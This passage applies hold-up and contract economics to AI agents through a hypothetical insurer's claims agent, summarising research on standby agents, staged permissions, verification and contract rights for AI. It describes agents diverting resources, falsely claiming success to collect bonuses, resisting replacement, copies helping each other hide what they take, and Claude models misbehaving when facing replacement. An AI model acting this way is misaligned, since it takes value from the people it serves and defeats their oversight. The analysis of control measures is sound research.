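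Pinter's firms can't produce anything without AI, and they can't choose between AI providers, so the model has no counterpart to the $10,500 ceiling or the replacement threshold. The paper leaves the choice between providers to future work. Combining the model with the insurer example suggests another effect of falling wages. If widespread diversion made claims handlers cheaper to hire, the insurer would lose less by doing without AI. If its fallback rose from $4,500 to $5,500, the ceiling would fall to $9,500, whatever the agent thought of the insurer's profit.

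### Verification and common control

In an extension, Pinter lets owners pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder for an agent to get credit for code that doesn't work. Verification reduces ψ, so agents divert less. But when every firm verifies more, useful production grows, wages rise, and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which offsets part of the gain. Without common risk, owners would buy slightly too much verification, because each ignores its effect on wages. With common risk, verification also protects other firms, so owners may buy too much or too little.

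Moving a little money from AI capacity to verification helps more reliably. If firms already divert some capacity and the feedback is not too strong, this shift raises useful output slightly and makes a common loss less likely, without changing spending. For the insurer, this would mean buying somewhat less computing power and paying someone to check how the agent uses it.

Pinter also considers one controller that directs the agents of many firms, as a shared AI provider might. Unlike a single small agent, this controller takes account of two effects of diverting capacity. Diversion lowers wages, which saves money for all its firms and makes diversion more attractive, but it also exposes them all to the common loss, which makes diversion less attractive. Concentrated control can therefore increase or reduce diversion. If the common risk were fixed, only the wage effect would remain. In the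 example above, a controller of every firm would then behave as if its weight on the proxy score were two-thirds higher, and a controller of half the firms as if it were a quarter higher.

Copies of one agent at many insurers would become a single controller in Pinter's sense only if they coordinated their choices or their provider directed them together. If each copy decided separately, it would ignore its small effect on wages and on the common risk.

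### Where the numbers come from

Nobody has measured how much capacity firms' AI agents divert, so Pinter asked four language models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.7, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash) for plausible values. Each gave three assessments of a hypothetical population of 10,000 software firms over one year. The questions covered how much capacity agents would divert if there were no common risk, how likely a common loss would be if they diverted 10%, and how much income would remain after that loss. Pinter couldn't verify the models' exact versions or settings.

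The central answers imply a single outcome in which diversion is low, between 1.0% and 6.6% of capacity, and the chance of common loss is between 0.1% and 1.3% a year. Common risk adds at most 0.13 percentage points to diversion. Pinter points out that the low diversion is largely an input, because the models' answers to the first question were already based on it. The calculation does show that the feedback from common risk is weak at those values.

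The less favorable answers differ widely. The models also supplied 36 scenarios, two of which imply a common loss with probabilities of about 68% and 83%. Pinter built another combination, which no model had proposed, from the range of a single model's answers, and it produced three possible outcomes. The scale of the proxy reward, which Pinter assumed rather than asked about, also affects whether more than one outcome is possible.

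Language models' answers are weak evidence of how they behave when they run parts of a firm. The four models may have drawn on the same published speculation, so their twelve similar answers may be much weaker evidence than twelve independent ones. Pinter proposes estimating the economic model from data on how much capacity agents divert and how they respond to reward rules and market prices. An insurer that reworked samples of its closed files and recorded the purpose of each computing job would already be collecting some of that data.

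## Which remedies still work when the asset has goals?

An insurer that owns its AI claims agent has already used one classical remedy, buying the asset, but can still lose value to the agent. The other remedies (contracts, bonds and reputation) work by leaving whoever cheats worse off, so they require a party that a court can punish or that has something to lose.

### Contracts

An explicit contract needs a party that can be sued. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, point out that AI systems have no legal rights or duties and belong to the companies that create them. If the claims agent overpays garages, the insurer can't sue it, and the agent has no money to pay damages.

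The insurer can sue the developer if their contract covers the loss. A lawsuit works best for conduct that leaves a clear record, such as using the payment password outside the payment system, and works badly when an agent doesn't ask for a photograph because its instructions let it choose. Even a clear breach can take years to resolve. Klein and colleagues report that nearly three years after Westinghouse cancelled its commitments to supply uranium, the courts had not decided the lawsuits, and the customers that settled had accepted much less than their contracts promised.

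An insurer that loses $1,200 a month in overpayments is unlikely to start such a lawsuit, but it could agree on a cheaper procedure in advance. Klein and colleagues mention compulsory arbitration and clauses that directly impose a cost on the party that cheats. For example, an independent assessor could rework a sample of closed files every quarter, and the developer could refund any overpayment above an average of 50 cents a file. If the sample showed $1.20 a file, the refund on the quarter's 3,000 files would be $2,100. The refund gives the developer a reason to retrain the agent, but it doesn't deter the agent, which keeps whatever it gained.

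A law could instead impose duties on AI systems directly. Salib and Goldstein doubt this would work for human-level systems. A system whose goals differ from its owner's already expects the owner to switch it off or reprogram it, because the owner will prefer a replacement with closer goals. A further penalty therefore adds little. The same reasoning could apply to a simpler agent that plans ahead. If the claims agent knows that the insurer will retire it in March whatever it does, a threat to retire it in February puts at most one month of operation at risk.

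### Bonds and reputation

A bond is money that a supplier forfeits if it cheats, and a steady premium above cost has the same effect. Suppose the insurer pays a human contractor $500 a month more than he could earn elsewhere and expects to keep him for 24 months. Ignoring interest, he would lose $12,000 by cheating, so he won't cheat for a smaller one-time gain. After 18 months he would lose only $3,000.

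If both sides know which month is the last, the arrangement breaks down. The contractor has no reason to behave in that month, so trust can't matter then, and the same argument applies to each earlier month in turn. Klein and colleagues suggest using a third party, such as an escrow agent, or relying on a brand name that the supplier could sell. A supplier who cheats his last customer then gets less for the name.

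A bond can take the form of equipment instead of cash. The ice cream chain Tastee-Freez made its franchisees buy all their equipment except one patented part, which it rented to them for a dollar a month. The equipment was worth little without that part, so a franchisee who let quality slip and lost the franchise also lost most of the money he had put into it. The chain could also use this arrangement to exploit honest franchisees, but Klein and colleagues think its need to attract new franchisees partly restrained it.

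The insurer could set aside computing capacity for the claims agent's own purposes and withdraw it if the agent misbehaves. That would deter only an agent that wants the capacity, looks far enough ahead to mind losing it, and believes the insurer will keep its word. Because the insurer controls the capacity throughout, the agent would have to trust the insurer much as the franchisees had to trust the chain.

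Reputation also has to matter to whoever makes the decision. Klein and colleagues note that the leaders of a farm workers' union don't own the union and can't sell it, so they may prefer gains during their time in office to preserving its reputation. Similarly, if a copy of the claims agent overpays garages, other insurers may stop buying the model, but the developer and any future copies bear that loss. An agent that cared about other copies would have more to lose, and some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face gave up their own chance of passing to help others. But such an agent might also help other copies hide what they take.

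Reputation is more useful to the insurer as information. One company's audit of an agent is evidence about every copy of the same version that does similar work, whereas an audit of one claims handler shows little about another. This evidence goes out of date when the developer releases a new version.

Klein (1996), in *Why Hold-Ups Occur*, argues that courts and private sanctions work together. Each party has a limited amount of *private enforcement capital*, which is roughly what it would lose if the other side ended the relationship, and contract terms can make that amount sufficient in more situations. Suppose the developer earns $600 a month from the insurer and expects to for 24 months. Leaving aside the effect on its other customers, it will spend up to $14,400 to keep this one, so it will correct a fault that costs $10,000 to fix but not one that costs $20,000. If the contract also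 makes it refund $8,000 for a fault it leaves in place, it will correct both. The claims agent may have no enforcement capital of its own, and then contract terms cannot supplement it.

### Making the agent cheaper to replace

The insurer can also reduce the appropriable quasi-rent by lowering switching costs. This works whether the agent wants something, fears something or merely drifts.

One remedy is to keep the agent's notes and rules in open formats that another system can read. Xie (2026), in *Developer Investment in Agentic Platforms*, models a related remedy, *portability*. In this model, a platform that hosts other companies' AI agents can capture the quasi-rents. Developers build workflows, connections and a record of completed tasks on the platform, which can then raise its fees. If they have the right to take part of that record elsewhere, the platform can't capture the whole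 return on their investment, so they invest more. The platform may earn enough from the extra activity to grant the right voluntarily. Unlike a promise never to raise fees, portability leaves the platform free to respond when its costs change.

The insurer is in the same position as the developers, except that its own agent captures the quasi-rent. Xie separates the right to export a record from the destination's willingness to accept it, because a record that another system can read may still be useless to it. The record may be out of date after the underlying model changes, and may contain private information. Suppose $40,000 of the insurer's $96,000 moving cost goes on rebuilding the old agent's knowledge. If the insurer can export 80% of the notes and the rival can use half of what it receives, 40% of the knowledge carries over and the insurer saves $16,000. The moving cost falls to $80,000,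 or $3,333 a month, and the quasi-rent falls from $5,000 to $4,333.

The agent writes the notes, so it could leave out what a successor would need. The insurer can check by giving the notes to a fresh copy of the agent each quarter and having it handle old claims. If the copy does much worse than the original agent, the notes are incomplete. This test doesn't require the agent to be honest or the insurer to know why the notes are incomplete.

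Keeping staff skilled works the same way. The handlers' loss of skill raised the quasi-rent from $5,000 to $6,000. If regular practice on ordinary claims prevents this and costs $400 a month, it pays for itself only if the agent would otherwise take more than $5,400. Practised handlers can also judge samples of the agent's work, so the insurer may want them even if the agent would take less. But if skills return quickly, as the Norwegian colonoscopy trial suggests, practice prevents a smaller loss.

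### A standby agent

If the insurer kept a rival agent connected and ready, as in the test for hold-up, the moving cost would fall to $24,000 and the quasi-rent would fall from $5,000 to $2,000. Suppose that keeping the rival ready, including a monthly test on recent claims, costs $1,500 a month.

| Agent would take without a standby | Agent can take with a standby | Monthly saving | Saving less the $1,500 cost |
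|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 | −$1,500 |
| $3,000 | $2,000 | $1,000 | −$500 |
| $3,500 | $2,000 | $1,500 | $0 |
| $5,000 | $2,000 | $3,000 | $1,500 |

The standby pays for itself only if the agent would otherwise take more than $3,500 a month. The same figures hold for an agent that doesn't know about the standby or doesn't respond to it. If such an agent's conduct costs the insurer $5,000 a month, the insurer can switch and keep $13,000 a month instead of $10,000.

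These figures assume that the standby agent takes nothing. If it would take $2,000 a month, the claims agent could take up to $7,000 without a standby and up to $4,000 with one. The insurer still gains $3,000 a month from the lower limit, but the standby is now worth its cost only if the claims agent would otherwise take more than $5,500.

The larger benefit may be that the insurer decides to install the agent at all. When it expected undocumented workflows to raise the threshold to $7,000, it preferred to handle claims without AI, which nets $4,500 a month. If monthly testing kept the cost of moving to the standby at $24,000 despite those workflows, the insurer would install the agent because it would net $7,500 a month, which is $15,000 less $4,000 for installation, $2,000 taken by the agent and $1,500 for the standby.

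A standby agent is partly a waste, like the publisher's standby facilities, but it also gives the insurer a backup if the main agent breaks down and something to compare the main agent with.

### Cheaper sanctions and staged authority

The insurer may not need a standby if it can stop each kind of taking separately. With the caps, reviews and checks that limited the agent to taking $2,900 a month, a standby would save at most $900 and cost $1,500.

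A sanction can also narrow a permission instead of withdrawing it. The payment password cost the insurer $800 a month in expected losses, and having a person approve every payment would cost $1,000, so the insurer would keep the existing arrangement. But the agent could be allowed to make small payments alone while a person approved the rest for $250 a month. If this limited the damage from an incident to $60,000, a 2% yearly chance of one would mean expected losses of $100 a month. The total would be $350 a month, less than half the original loss.

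Su proposes a ladder of five levels for a personal agent's authority. At the lowest level, the agent can only read files and messages. It can then earn permission to write drafts, to send messages, and to run programs and use paid services. Sending messages requires a score of at least 0.7, based on verified results, and running programs and using paid services requires at least 0.8. At the top level, which covers spending money, signing and deleting, a person must approve each action. A verified incident moves the agent down automatically. The software that connects the agent to its tools enforces these limits, because an instruction in the prompt would work only if the agent followed it.

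An agent that wanted more access could behave well until it reached the fourth level. Granting authority in stages doesn't prevent this, but it limits the damage while the insurer knows little, and the approvals at the top level never lapse. Su also warns that firms in a hurry may gradually lower the requirements for promotion. The insurer also has reason to go slowly because garages and accounts staff build their routines around whatever the agent is allowed to do. If each permission expired after a month unless a manager renewed it, fewer people would rely on it.

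Restricting an agent can sacrifice more value than it protects. In Su's simulation, reducing the agent's average authority from about 3.6 to 1 cut the value it produced per unit of resources by 75%, because it could no longer do many of its tasks.

### Giving the agent something to lose

The same scheme pays the agent in computing credits. Su divides the pay into a basic budget for each task, a bonus paid only for verified results, and a reserve paid only if the agent stays through a minimum number of reviews. The reserve and the agent's continuing identity are meant to give the agent a reason to care about the future.

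How much it must matter depends on what the agent gains by slacking. Let u_L be the agent's payoff per period from low effort and u_H its payoff from high effort. The agent works hard if it weighs the next period at least δ* times as much as the present one, where

δ* = (u_L − u_H) / u_L

With invented payoffs of 10 for low effort and 6 for high effort, the threshold δ* is 0.4. This formula assumes that low effort ends the arrangement at once and high effort never does, although either can succeed or fail in the model. If high effort ended the arrangement in 5% of periods and low effort in 20%, the threshold would be about 0.85. An agent therefore has to care a great deal about the future to choose high effort if its principal can't easily tell bad luck from low effort.

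Su simulated 3,000 tasks under four schemes.

| Scheme | Tasks completed | Claimed successes that were false | Value per unit of resources | Net value after paying bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed settings, no bonus | 54.4% | 33.3% | 7.09 | 5,269 |
| Bonus for claimed success | 54.7% | 33.3% | 7.12 | −3,166 |
| Bonus for results with some checking | 63.2% | 14.8% | 5.06 | −766 |
| Full scheme | 81.1% | 11.5% | 16.67 | 6,986 |

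The second row shows why the insurer should not pay bonuses based on an agent's own reports. The agent did no more useful work, and the bonuses turned a gain into a loss. Checking the reports reduced false claims, much as verification discourages diversion in Pinter's model. But checking cost more than it brought in until the scheme also matched computing power and authority to each task.

The full scheme's advantage is weak evidence about tenure. Removing tenure lowered the value per unit of resources by only 0.1%, while removing the matching of resources to tasks lowered it by 79%. Su explains that the simulated bonuses were already large enough to make effort worthwhile, so the prospect of future rewards added nothing. The simulation also gave the agent an intrinsic motive to work only under the full scheme, so the researcher's assumptions account for part of its higher effort.

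The 240 runs with real language models don't fill this gap, because they included no test of pay or tenure. The result on the hardest tasks is also weaker than the abstract suggests. The abstract gives a p-value of 0.008 for the improvement from 60% to 100%, but the body of the paper reports that figure for a comparison across all 60 tasks. Only 15 tasks were in the hardest group, and six of them went from failure to success. If the extra computing power made no difference, all six changes would go in the same direction about 3% of the time.

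A scheme like this could create the problem it is meant to solve. Su acknowledges that making continued operation valuable to an agent also gives it something to lose from termination, and that a capable agent could learn to protect its position. The claims agent could do so by taking less, which is what the insurer wants, or by making itself harder to replace, as Shleifer and Vishny's managers did. Su's safeguards include low initial authority, several independent checks, and the owner's freedom to reset the agent's identity and memory without negotiating. If a reset erased the agent's notes, the insurer would also lose the $1,000 a month that the agent's learning had added. The insurer could avoid this by storing the notes separately from the agent's pay and tenure record.

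### Contract rights and deals

Salib and Goldstein propose letting human-level AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for harm. Companies already have these rights, although they are not human either. Salib and Goldstein want to prevent catastrophic conflict rather than protect firms from losses, but the rights they propose would also let an AI system post a bond and enter a binding contract.

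In one game, people and an AI system each choose whether to attack the other. Each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Attacking is better for each side whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000.

Whether a ban on deleting AI systems helps depends on the payoffs. Suppose the ban moves 1,500 from people to an AI system that obeys them. The system gets 1,500 by obeying and 1,000 by fighting, so it obeys. People get 3,500 by making it work for them and 3,000 by leaving it alone, so they keep it at work. But if a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 to people, the system must receive more than 1,000 to obey, which leaves people less than 2,999, so they no longer gain by exploiting it. Salib and Goldstein add that people lose something every time they honour such a right, so an AI system would expect them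 to abandon it.

Trade benefits both sides. People might provide computing power that an AI system can use for its own goals and receive a cure for a cancer in return. No court could enforce a promise not to destroy the other side, because nobody would be left to sue. Courts could enforce billions of small exchanges, though, and Salib and Goldstein argue that the expected value of those exchanges would make peace the better choice. They say that the legal rights needed for this trade would not remove every risk of conflict.

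Contract rights would have a drawback for the insurer. An agent with property could post a bond and pay damages, but if it could also sell its work to another insurer and keep the proceeds, it could threaten to leave. It would then have the peach pickers' leverage, which an owned agent ordinarily lacks.

Some AI safety researchers have proposed deals that need no new legal rights. A developer might offer a model computing time, or a donation to a cause it chooses, if the model reveals that its goals conflict with the developer's. The offer has the same weakness as an unverified bonus, because a model with no such conflict could claim to have one to get the reward.

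Paying the claims agent doesn't by itself limit what it takes. If the insurer pays the agent $1,000 a month in computing capacity, the insurer will still keep it until the payment and the taking together reach $5,000 a month. An agent that was already taking $5,000 has to cut back by $1,000, but one that was taking nothing costs the insurer $1,000 more. Paying an agent to stop also rewards the agents that started and may teach others to do the same.

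The insurer can avoid some of this by paying only for things it would buy from an honest agent. Suppose it offers the $1,000 for a manual that lets a successor run the undocumented workflows, and checks the manual with a fresh copy. The manual cuts the threshold from $7,000 to $5,000. An agent trying to take as much as it could would lose $2,000 a month by supplying the manual, so it would probably refuse or leave things out. An agent that had simply never had a reason to write things down would not have that objection.

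### Retired models

In November 2025 Anthropic committed to keep the weights (the learned parameters) of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview models before retiring them and record their preferences, though it did not commit to acting on them. It made these commitments partly because some Claude models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement. A model that expects its developer to preserve it may have less reason to resist retirement.

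This kind of provision can also backfire for a firm that relies on the threat of replacement. In the game where the claims agent thought the threshold was equally likely to be $3,000, $5,000 or $7,000, it took $5,000, on the assumption that it gained nothing after replacement. Suppose retirement is instead worth $3,500 a month to it. Taking $5,000 then gives it an average of $4,500 and taking $7,000 gives it $4,667, so it takes $7,000 and the insurer replaces it two times in three.

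Preserved weights may be worth much less than that to an agent, or nothing at all. If the agent did value retirement, the insurer could make the provision depend on good conduct, like a pension that a dismissed employee loses. An agent that took too much would then again gain nothing from being replaced. However, Klein and colleagues note that a large final payment has a last-period problem, because the payer can refuse to pay once the work is done. A retired agent could not complain, so it would have reason to believe the promise only if someone other than the insurer, such as the developer, controlled the payment.
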